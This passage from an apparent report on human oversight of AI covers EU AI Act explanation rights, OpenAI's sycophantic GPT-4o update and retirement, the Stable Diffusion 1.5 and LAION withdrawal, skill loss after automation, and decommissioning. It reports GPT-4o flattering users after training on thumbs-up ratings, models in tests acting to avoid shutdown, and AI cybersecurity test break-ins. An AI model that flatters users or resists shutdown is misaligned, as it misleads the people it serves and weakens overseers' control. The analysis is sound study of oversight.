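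Laux's approach suits the problem of overseers' intentions, which Article 14 leaves out. The Robodebt staff who had targets for debt notices needed someone outside their chain of command to examine their decisions. The approach costs more because collective decisions take more staff time. The AI Act adopts parts of it through the two-person rule, the logs and the national authorities' power to investigate, but the deployer still usually chooses, pays and supervises its own overseers.

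In *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), Banks criticises Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as a relationship between one person and one machine. Drawing on research into how experts work, she argues that professionals develop the judgment to question a system through contact with colleagues, developers and the people affected by their decisions. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan, for example, may ask a colleague. If software offers a confident answer first, the radiologist may stop asking, and both lose practice in explaining and defending a judgment.

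Banks supports this concern with a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did. Users preferred such models and were more likely to return to them. The evidence is indirect because agreeing with a user is different from giving a user a wrong medical recommendation. It also does not show that courts or hospitals with more conversation catch more errors.

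Her account still fits several failures that a better interface would not have prevented. An American analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed, but recorded this in a system cut off from the main database. Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood whether a test environment had internet access. In both cases, someone had or could easily have obtained the information that would have prevented the harm, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

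The AI Act formally creates some of these connections. Deployers must report problems to developers, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Notifying people involves less than the cooperation Banks has in mind, in which professionals help design and monitor the system. This may be a limit of legislation in general, since legislators can require an employer to send a notice far more easily than they can make two departments talk to each other. An employer could go further than the law requires by giving reviewers paid time to discuss difficult cases with each other and with the developer.

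### What the person affected can do

A person harmed by a decision often has information that neither the system nor the reviewer has. A suspended driver may be able to explain an odd route, and a parent may have the receipt that an office lost. A right to contest the decision lets the person present this information, though usually after the decision has taken effect.

Under the EU AI Act, deployers must inform people when certain high-risk systems make or assist in decisions about them. The European Commission's *Article 86* page adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not include a right to have the decision changed. People can also complain to their national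 market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains, but that authority's job is to make systems comply with the Act, not to reopen individual decisions.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know why it went against them. The Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data.

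The GDPR and the AI Act fit together awkwardly. Suppose an AI tool ranks a job applicant near the bottom and a recruiter rejects her. If the recruiter merely clicked through the list, the decision was in effect solely automated, and under Article 22 of the GDPR she can generally demand human intervention and contest the result. If the recruiter really considered her application, Article 22 does not apply. From December 2027 she will be entitled to an explanation under the AI Act, but she will have to seek a remedy under other laws, such as discrimination law. Her rights therefore depend on the quality of a review she did not see, and the employer holds the evidence about it.

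artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation. But the duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them starts only with the postponed rules, so until then many will not know that there is anything to ask about.

A right to a new decision would give applicants more power. Someone who has the applicant's reply but has not seen the AI's ranking should make the new decision, because a second reviewer who sees the ranking may defer to it as the first one did. The decision would also have to come quickly. The Uber drivers, whose livelihoods were at stake, went to court in 2020 and did not win their appeal until 2023.

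## Withdrawing a model: GPT-4o and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Recalling a model works only on copies that somebody can find and delete. GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for more than a year. OpenAI ran it on its own computers, so it could change or remove the model for every ChatGPT user at once. In October 2022, the company Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Runway deleted its copy in August 2024, but anyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it.

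### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fullest account of what went wrong is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal to the model's reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the added signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

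Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, gave the model to a small number of users, and had expert staff talk to it at length. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it before release, and nobody had told the experts to look for it. Despite the experts' impressions, the company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

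The user trial was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just added the same kind of feedback to the training. A model that had learned to earn good ratings would be likely to do well in the trial.

The experts did better than most participants in the heart-sound trial because they noticed that something had changed. But they could not block the release, and the people who could had measurements that favoured it. OpenAI has since said it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to announce small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

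OpenAI undid the update quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. This comes from OpenAI's own account, in which the company is fairly critical of itself but does not identify who made the decision or how many experts had doubts.

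### A retirement reversed within a day

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes how existing conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. One aim was to spare people a confusing menu of models by having the software choose for them. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that connects other companies' programs to its models, kept their access.

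Users objected within hours. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described losing a friend. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August everyone on a paid plan had it again, but free users did not. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it, and he said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for their work, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports.

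Even after subscribers got GPT-4o back, ChatGPT did not always use it. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). It did this for safety, having admitted in August that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But some people had kept GPT-4o for exactly these conversations.

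### Two weeks' notice

In November 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would end API access to one version of GPT-4o in February 2026. A spokesperson said the company had announced no schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it would remove the model. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the warmth and creativity people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026).

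The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not specify which users it had counted. If it counted all users, most could not have chosen GPT-4o, which had been available only on paid plans since August. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000 people. The true number may differ a good deal, because fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a week, and the service has grown.

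| Date | Where GPT-4o access ended |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | ChatGPT, reversed within days for paying users |
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT, for individual users |
| 17 February 2026 | API, the version that followed ChatGPT's updates |
| 3 April 2026 | Custom versions of ChatGPT belonging to business and education customers |
| 23 October 2026 | API, the original version of May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 | API, the remaining general-purpose text versions |

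Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT for seven weeks after individuals lost access, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers had the most time, and they are the only group with a published notice period. OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster.

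OpenAI does not seem to have kept that promise for GPT-4o. It announced the January 2027 shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. Its list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter period and shows that GPT-5 received exactly six months. Three months is the minimum for specialised variants, but these GPT-4o versions look like ordinary ones. On 30 October, someone complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

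### What users said they had lost

Researchers have studied the protests mainly through posts with the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the days around the August removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Posts that described users' loss of choice were more likely to demand rights, and Lai concluded from this that the forced switch helped turn private disappointment into collective protest.

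Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts with a specific demand, the most common was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46%), followed by bringing the model back or keeping it available (42%). About 1% included a demand for compensation.

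Neither set of posts is representative of ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu also had a language model sort the posts and has not finished checking how reliably it did so.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 occasions on which a company changed or shut down an AI that people used for companionship, including the withdrawal of GPT-4o. To look for signs of harm, they analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments for 19 of these occasions, from the 90 days before each change and the two weeks after it. Language that their software classed as anxious, stressed or suicidal became more common as soon as the change took effect. Several kinds of distress increased more when people lost something their relationship with the AI had depended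 on, such as the model itself or a type of conversation. The increases also tended to be larger when the company gave no practical help with the transition.

The study measures how communities write and does not diagnose anyone, and people write more about loss when it is the current topic. It also left out most changes that had provoked no documented complaints, so the average reaction to a change of model is probably milder than the study found. However, it compared the posts with those of three unrelated communities over the same periods, which makes an outside event a less likely explanation for the increase.

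Companies could reduce some of this distress fairly cheaply. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction was about to end than when it ended suddenly. The warning helped the most attached people most. In 20 of the 30 cases, the company had not explained the change adequately beforehand, and in 22 it offered no help, such as a way to export conversations. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five online communities of AI companion users, found that no major platform had deliberately designed how such a relationship should end.

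### Influence without a formal say

Users influenced OpenAI's reversal in August, but they had no control over GPT-4o in Manheim and Homewood's sense, because they could not start the model or keep it running. They had influence because OpenAI wanted their subscriptions, and Altman made the limits of that influence clear from the start by tying the model's future to how many people used it.

The events of February support this. Wu found that posting under the hashtag peaked around the final removal, and Small (2026) reported in Entrepreneur that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save the model. OpenAI removed it anyway. The company said that few people still used GPT-4o and that it had better replacements to offer. It therefore had much less to lose than in August, and the protest achieved less even though it was louder.

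A good argument against giving users a veto is that a company might then have to keep running a harmful model. If a model encourages delusion or dependency in some people, those it affects most may also be the most determined to keep it. Several wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI specifically mention GPT-4o, according to Small, although OpenAI did not give them as a reason for the retirement.

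But users could have a formal say without a veto. A binding notice period would have prevented the worst of the disruption in August 2025 while leaving OpenAI free to retire the model. Platformer's columnist proposed a minimum of several months. The rule could include an exception for urgent dangers like the April update. Users could also have a right to written reasons, or to a hearing before somebody outside the product team. Altman promised "plenty of notice" without specifying how much, and when it turned out to be 15 days, users could only complain on social media again.

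Some people looked for ways to stop depending on OpenAI. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that users were building their own versions of the model before its removal in February. Any version that runs on GPT-4o through the API will stop working when API access ends. In October 2026 a campaigner therefore proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. He also complained that OpenAI was retiring the model as obsolete while treating it as too valuable ever to release.

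Publishing GPT-4o's weights would let these users keep the model permanently. But as with Stable Diffusion 1.5, nobody could then recall it, even though it features in wrongful death lawsuits.

### The images behind Stable Diffusion

The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on images from LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION had compiled from the web. It contained 5.86 billion links to images, each paired with descriptive text from the page where the image appeared. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that LAION collected these indiscriminately. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included over a thousand images of child sexual abuse.

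LAION took the dataset down that month. It then worked with the Stanford group and two child-protection organisations to check the dataset against over 16 million digital fingerprints of known illegal content, which let it find matches without opening the pictures. It removed 2,236 links and published a cleaned version in August 2024, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

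Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it, because deleting a link does not alter a model's weights. To remove the influence of particular images reliably, a developer would have to retrain the model without them, and people would then have to switch to the new model.

It is uncertain how much these images affected what Stable Diffusion can produce. LAION removed about one link in every 2.6 million, and the developers trained the model on selected parts of the dataset. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) confirms only that the training data for early versions included at least some illegal material. The lack of effective filtering may have mattered more than the individual files. But a developer who had known about the images in 2022 would have had enough reason to withhold the model.

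### Copies that outlast the original

Thiel had recommended that distributors stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible. Runway deleted the official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in August 2024, the same month LAION published the cleaned dataset. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove it. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone pointed them to another copy, and other users soon offered one on Hugging Face.

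Deleting the official copy therefore made the model slightly harder to find and removed Runway's apparent endorsement. It may have deterred some new users, but it could not affect people who already had the file, including any who wanted it to make child sexual abuse material. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that many older models without this kind of filtering were still readily available in 2025, as were models whose safeguards users had removed through further training.

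Withdrawn datasets had also stayed in use. In a 2021 study of nearly a thousand papers, Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found that researchers kept using two image datasets of people after their creators had withdrawn them, partly through copies and derived datasets. LAION-5B had also spread into products before its withdrawal. The developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of it, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that these models have millions of users.

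The use of a published model is harder to trace than the use of a dataset. Researchers normally name the data they used, so a journal can reject a paper based on a withdrawn dataset. But someone who generates pictures on a home computer does not have to tell anyone which model they used.

People whose pictures are in the training data have even less say than the users of GPT-4o. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked to have them removed. A member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Other researchers have gotten Stable Diffusion to produce near-copies of some of its training images. If a published model can reproduce a private photograph, deleting the original will not stop the model from reproducing it.

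### The case for publishing weights anyway

Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it. Nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4o's training data in the same way, so the absence of a similar scandal is not good evidence that the data is clean. Openness also allowed *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* to audit the program that selected attractive images for Stable Diffusion's training.

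This is an argument for publishing data, and a developer could let outsiders inspect its data without releasing the weights. Developers may also have become less open about their data. Stability AI, which trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION's data, described the sources for its 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3.5 only vaguely, and the same audit suggests that greater scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may be the reason.

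Published weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Wu sorted the #keep4o posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini for developers on 14 January 2027, after which outside researchers will generally be unable to rerun the analysis with the same model.

The other main argument is independence. After OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, Roetzer, a commentator at the Marketing AI Institute, remarked that with an open-source model "you can't roll these things back". He was right that a publisher cannot make anyone stop using a bad version. But people who ran a model on their own computers would have received the bad version only if they chose to install it, and they could have kept using the good one after 7 August. This stability can matter a great deal to a hospital or a small company that has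 tested one version carefully.

The same independence protects every use of the model, including those its publisher would most like to stop. Publishing the weights is therefore easiest to justify when the model's worst plausible use would be tolerable for as long as copies exist. A developer can judge this better if it hosts the model first and publishes the weights after seeing how people use it. This follows Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible while knowledge is poor. OpenAI has had more than two years to learn about GPT-4o, and has found reasons for caution.

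### Keeping the weights of a retired model

A developer can also retire a model without publishing or deleting its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models used significantly inside the company from then on. Anthropic did not promise to keep these models available for use, because the cost and complexity of serving models grow with the number on offer.

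Users lose access to a retired model whether it is preserved or deleted, but Anthropic can still bring back a model it has preserved. Because OpenAI had kept its older models, it could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and bring GPT-4o back in August. Investigators may also need a retired model. If a court has to decide years later whether a chatbot encouraged somebody to harm themselves, experts could test a preserved model instead of relying only on saved conversations and the company's records.

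A developer that keeps a model's weights has to protect them for as long as they exist, because a thief could publish them. Deleting every copy would end that risk, and might be right for an exceptionally dangerous model that nobody needs to study. Anthropic's commitment to keep weights is voluntary, so users and regulators have to trust the company to honor it.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the policy, including the value of old models for research and users' attachment to particular models. Platformer reported that about 200 people held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse in August 2025. Anthropic also cited safety because models in some tests have acted to avoid being switched off. It reasons that a model may have less cause to resist retirement if it will not be deleted, but nobody has yet shown that the promise changes how models behave.

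Anthropic also said that it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about its successors, without committing to act on them. It said that models might have interests, though this is uncertain. Even people who doubt that may find the interviews useful as a record of how the model described itself. The interviews are weak evidence of what a model would do, as the company found when it relied on its models' written reasoning to explain the break-ins of 2026.

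## After the system is switched off: lost skills and remaining effects

In 2015 a Finnish firm switched off a program that had handled part of its accounting work for years, and its accountants found that they could no longer do that work properly. A developer that has kept a model's weights can run the model again, but the accountants had to relearn their skills and were still doing so two years later.

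*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returned to it with more interviews. The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has almost 1,000 employees and provides accounting and other services to companies.

### What the accountants could no longer do

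The program dealt with fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, whose cost a company spreads over several years. In Finland, the amount a company writes off in its accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Suppose a company buys a machine for €10,000 and writes off €2,500 a year in its accounts but only €2,000 for tax. After three years the machine is worth €2,500 in the accounts and €4,000 for tax. Somebody has to record that €1,500 difference as it builds up, because it is hard to trace later.

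Accountants entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest. It produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form, and it suggested answers to questions the office might ask. The supplier updated the program whenever the law changed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count both rule-based software and machine learning as "cognitive automation", and this program seems to have been rule-based. The case is therefore indirect evidence about modern AI, though people can come to rely on either kind of system in much the same way.

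AccComp's managers dropped the program because they wanted one standard system for the whole company. They did not realise how much the accountants depended on it, and the new system had no functions for fixed assets. When the accountants had a chance to request features, they could not fully describe what the old program did. One accountant recalled that the managers had left out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences.

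Months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences, and some of the accountants had not known that anyone needed to. The firm had relied on one employee to follow changes in the rules and teach the others, and that person had left soon after the decision to drop the program. AccComp had to hire consultants from the program's supplier, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports.

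The accountants then relearned the work. They could still open old client records in the program, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked out how it had reached its figures. They also studied tax law, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

### How the loss went unnoticed

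Before the accountants had the program, mistakes in the reports and questions from the tax office regularly forced them to look closely at their own work. The program removed most of the mistakes, which had been the main sign of how well the accountants understood the task. They stopped following the calculations, lost interest in changes to the law, and sent off reports without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

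Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. As people practise less, they find the task harder and so have more reason to leave it to the software. A second circle involved the managers, who saw little reason to enforce training or assess anyone's skills because the program saved time and caused no visible trouble. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used this function. Knowing that an explanation was available may even have made them more comfortable about not looking at it.

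One of the accountants had long experience of the work and forgot part of it. Two others joined the department around the time the firm adopted the program and never learned the finer points of the work. Practice may bring back a forgotten skill, but someone who never had it needs to be taught, and after enough years the firm may have nobody left who can teach it.

The evidence is limited because only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, and they were describing the past. Nobody had tested their skills before or during the years of automation. The firm used the program for over a decade according to the first paper, but for seven years according to the second. Still, the missing allocations were a concrete failure, and the firm's managers and accountants described it similarly.

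Losing a skill is not always a problem. Few people need to write in cursive now that they can type, and AccComp's accountants wanted the automation back because it had spared them tedious work. The loss matters when people are still responsible for the result or may one day have to produce it themselves.

### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known medical evidence of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done with the AI off at four Polish centres.

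The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

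On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before the doctors had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefits of AI. If doctors who are used to AI perform worse without it, comparing assisted with unassisted examinations will make the AI look more helpful than it is.

The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. The increase came mainly from Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting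 lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test Osmani's explanation. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which may partly have been a return to normal after an unusually good period.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma, because they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had used the AI for only a few months. The researchers suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to decide without it. Attention might recover faster than the accountants' knowledge did, although a missed adenoma is just as serious for the patient whether the doctor lacked attention or knowledge.

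The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in this study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such evidence. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally after its removal. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

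| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their detection rate still looks higher after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The experienced doctors showed no clear change.

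The Norwegian trial is a better test of removing AI, because the Polish doctors kept using it on other days. But it was not randomised either, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. Since the Polish fall could have been as small as 1.6 points, the two studies do not really contradict each other.

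AI might even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent may explain the result. Together, the colonoscopy studies give reason to measure unaided performance, but not to assume that a few months of using AI will damage it. None of them covers a period nearly as long as the accountants' seven years.

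### Having the power to stop and being unable to use it

An organisation that has lost the skill to do a task may also lose practical control over the system that does it. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The organisation has the legal right and the technical means to stop the system.
2. The system does work that has to continue.
3. No person or other program can take over that work in time.
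4. Stopping the system would therefore do more damage than the organisation will accept, so it keeps the system running even when it has good reason to stop.

The second premise fails for some systems. The Dutch benefits office could stop its risk model fairly easily because payments did not depend on it. The third premise is mainly about whether the organisation has time to arrange a substitute before the missing work does serious harm. AccComp's tax reports could wait for consultants, while a hospital that relies on AI to read emergency scans might have only minutes.

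AccComp is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument, since it switched off the program and survived. But it did so without knowing what the consequences would be, and the consultants who rescued it came from the program's supplier. It still depended on the supplier after it stopped using the software, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that such dependence strengthens the supplier's position in negotiations.

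The fourth step depends on what the organisation is willing to endure. A firm might accept months of late reports to get rid of a program that was leaking its clients' data. "Cannot stop" often means that stopping would have consequences nobody wants to accept, and those consequences can change. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss a much more extreme outcome, the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation. They accept that delegation alone does not amount to this, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the case described by the four steps, the organisation keeps its decision rights after losing its replacement options.

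A fallback system undermines the third premise if it does the same work. AccComp had a replacement ready, but the replacement lacked a function that nobody knew they needed. A fallback must also be updated when the law changes, and a second AI model from the same developer may share the fault that made the first one unsafe. Even with a good fallback, the staff still lack the skill to do the work themselves, so the organisation continues to depend on having a system.

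Keeping skilled staff is difficult. AccComp's arrangement depended on one person, who resigned. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations adopt processes that preserve their staff's knowledge of the work. Regular work without AI is an obvious way to do this, though occasional unaided work may not be enough. The Polish doctors already had days without AI and still found fewer adenomas, possibly because of the AI. The Norwegian results are more encouraging for people who were skilled to begin with.

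Organisations could also rehearse a shutdown. If AccComp's accountants had prepared one client's tax report by hand each year and compared it with the program's version, they would probably have noticed the missing step while the program was still running. But preparing one report would not show whether they had enough people to do all the work by hand. Suppose a university that uses an admissions tool receives 6,000 applications, and reading one without the tool takes 20 minutes. Ten people who each read for 25 hours a week would need eight weeks to get through them. If offers are due in four weeks, they could not finish in time, however skilled they are. The university could hire more readers or postpone the offers, and a rehearsal would give it time to plan for either. None of the studies above tested rehearsals, so the case for them rests on reasoning like this.

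### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system, both in the organisation and in the lives of the people it dealt with. He divides this debris into six categories, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Category | What remains | Evidence that Frimpong offers |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Public distrust of the organisation | The Dutch cabinet's resignation |
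| Accountability | Harm that nobody has clear responsibility for repairing | Slow compensation of Dutch parents |
| Capability | Staff who can no longer do the work well | The 2018 paper on AccComp and older research on automation |
| Data | Wrong scores or labels in the records | A hypothetical example and general research on biased data |
| Procedure | Routines that still assume the system's output | Mainly an inference from Amazon's hiring tool |
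| Equity | Lasting harm to particular people | Debts of Dutch families and children taken into care |

Amazon's tool, developed between 2014 and 2017, gave job applicants one to five stars. It had learned from a decade of hiring decisions, most of which had favoured men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project when it could not reliably correct the bias. Recruiters who had seen the ratings plausibly went on applying similar standards, but nobody outside Amazon has documented this, and Frimpong describes it as an inference.

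The Dutch evidence is much stronger for the harm than for the AI's role in it, because the model was only a small part of the scandal. Compensation, for example, would probably have been slow even if officials had chosen every case by hand.

The data category deserves more attention than the evidence for it suggests, because the mechanism is simple. Deleting a model does not delete the scores it has written into thousands of files. A mark like the one Dutch officials put on some families, which sent every later claim to a manual check, could easily outlast the system that first flagged them. An organisation can search its own records for such marks much more easily than it can establish whether a recruiter's judgment has changed. The categories leave out losses that the withdrawal itself causes, such as the distress of people attached to GPT-4o.

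Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. The organisation would preserve the system's outputs and logs, look for contaminated data, assess whether staff can still do the work, keep a channel open for complaints, and name someone responsible for the remaining problems. He recognises that a failing organisation would be collecting evidence against itself, so he expects the checklist to work only if regulators or large customers require it and those who report honestly have some legal protection. That protection would have to cover the act of reporting without shielding the organisation from claims by the people it harmed.

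### Planning the end

*Statement 40* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to plan before they shut a system down. The plan must identify which components the agency will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and explain why. The agency must analyse the effects on its operations, the people involved and its legal obligations, including what depends on the system and what could replace it. It must also tell employees, partners and users when and why the system will shut down, address their concerns, and help them find alternatives.

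An analysis of this kind would have helped AccComp only if the firm had done more than ask its staff what they needed, because the accountants could not list a function they did not know existed. Someone would have had to work through the program's documentation, or run the old and new systems side by side and compare the reports. *Statement 40* does not expressly require such a trial. Its list of people to inform also does not mention those the system made decisions about, such as applicants rejected by a faulty version.

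An earlier problem with military systems is telling when software has reached the end of its life. Code does not wear out as metal and engines do, but a program that recognises an enemy's vehicles can become useless when the enemy buys different ones. *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), announces a two-year project on the subject and warns that running a system after it is no longer fit for purpose creates both safety and legal risks.

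The project, which UNIDIR hopes will inform international technical standards, is meant to determine what counts as the end of life of software, what forms decommissioning can take, and when repurposing a system counts as decommissioning. If an army moves a targeting program to border surveillance and records the old system as retired, the same model and data may remain in use, possibly under weaker rules. Because civilian and military systems increasingly share technology and data, parts of a system may also keep running elsewhere after an army retires its own version.

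## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the cases, the person who visibly checked the system's work had less influence on the result than someone who had acted earlier. The table compares the cases on the four conditions Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

| Case | Stage that did most to decide the outcome | Stage with a visible human check | What the people at that check lacked | Stopping and undoing |
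|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare model | Design, together with the recovery rule | Operation: officials examined selected claims | Epistemic access to the reason for selection | Managers could stop the model but could not undo much of the harm |
| Cybersecurity tests of AI models | Testing: how staff isolated the exercises | Testing: staff noticed odd traffic or searched records later | Epistemic access while the tests ran | Staff could end the tests but not undo the intrusions |
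| Heart-sound trial | Operation: the AI's accuracy fell | Operation: physicians gave the final answer | Epistemic access to the decline | Physicians could reject any recommendation |
| Coding agents' permission prompts | Design of the prompts | Operation: users approved commands | Probably self-control, as attention faded | Users can stop the agent but cannot reverse every command |
| Lavender, as officers described it | Decision to rely on it despite a 10% error rate | Operation: a check of about 20 seconds | Epistemic access | Officers could refuse a target, but a strike was final |
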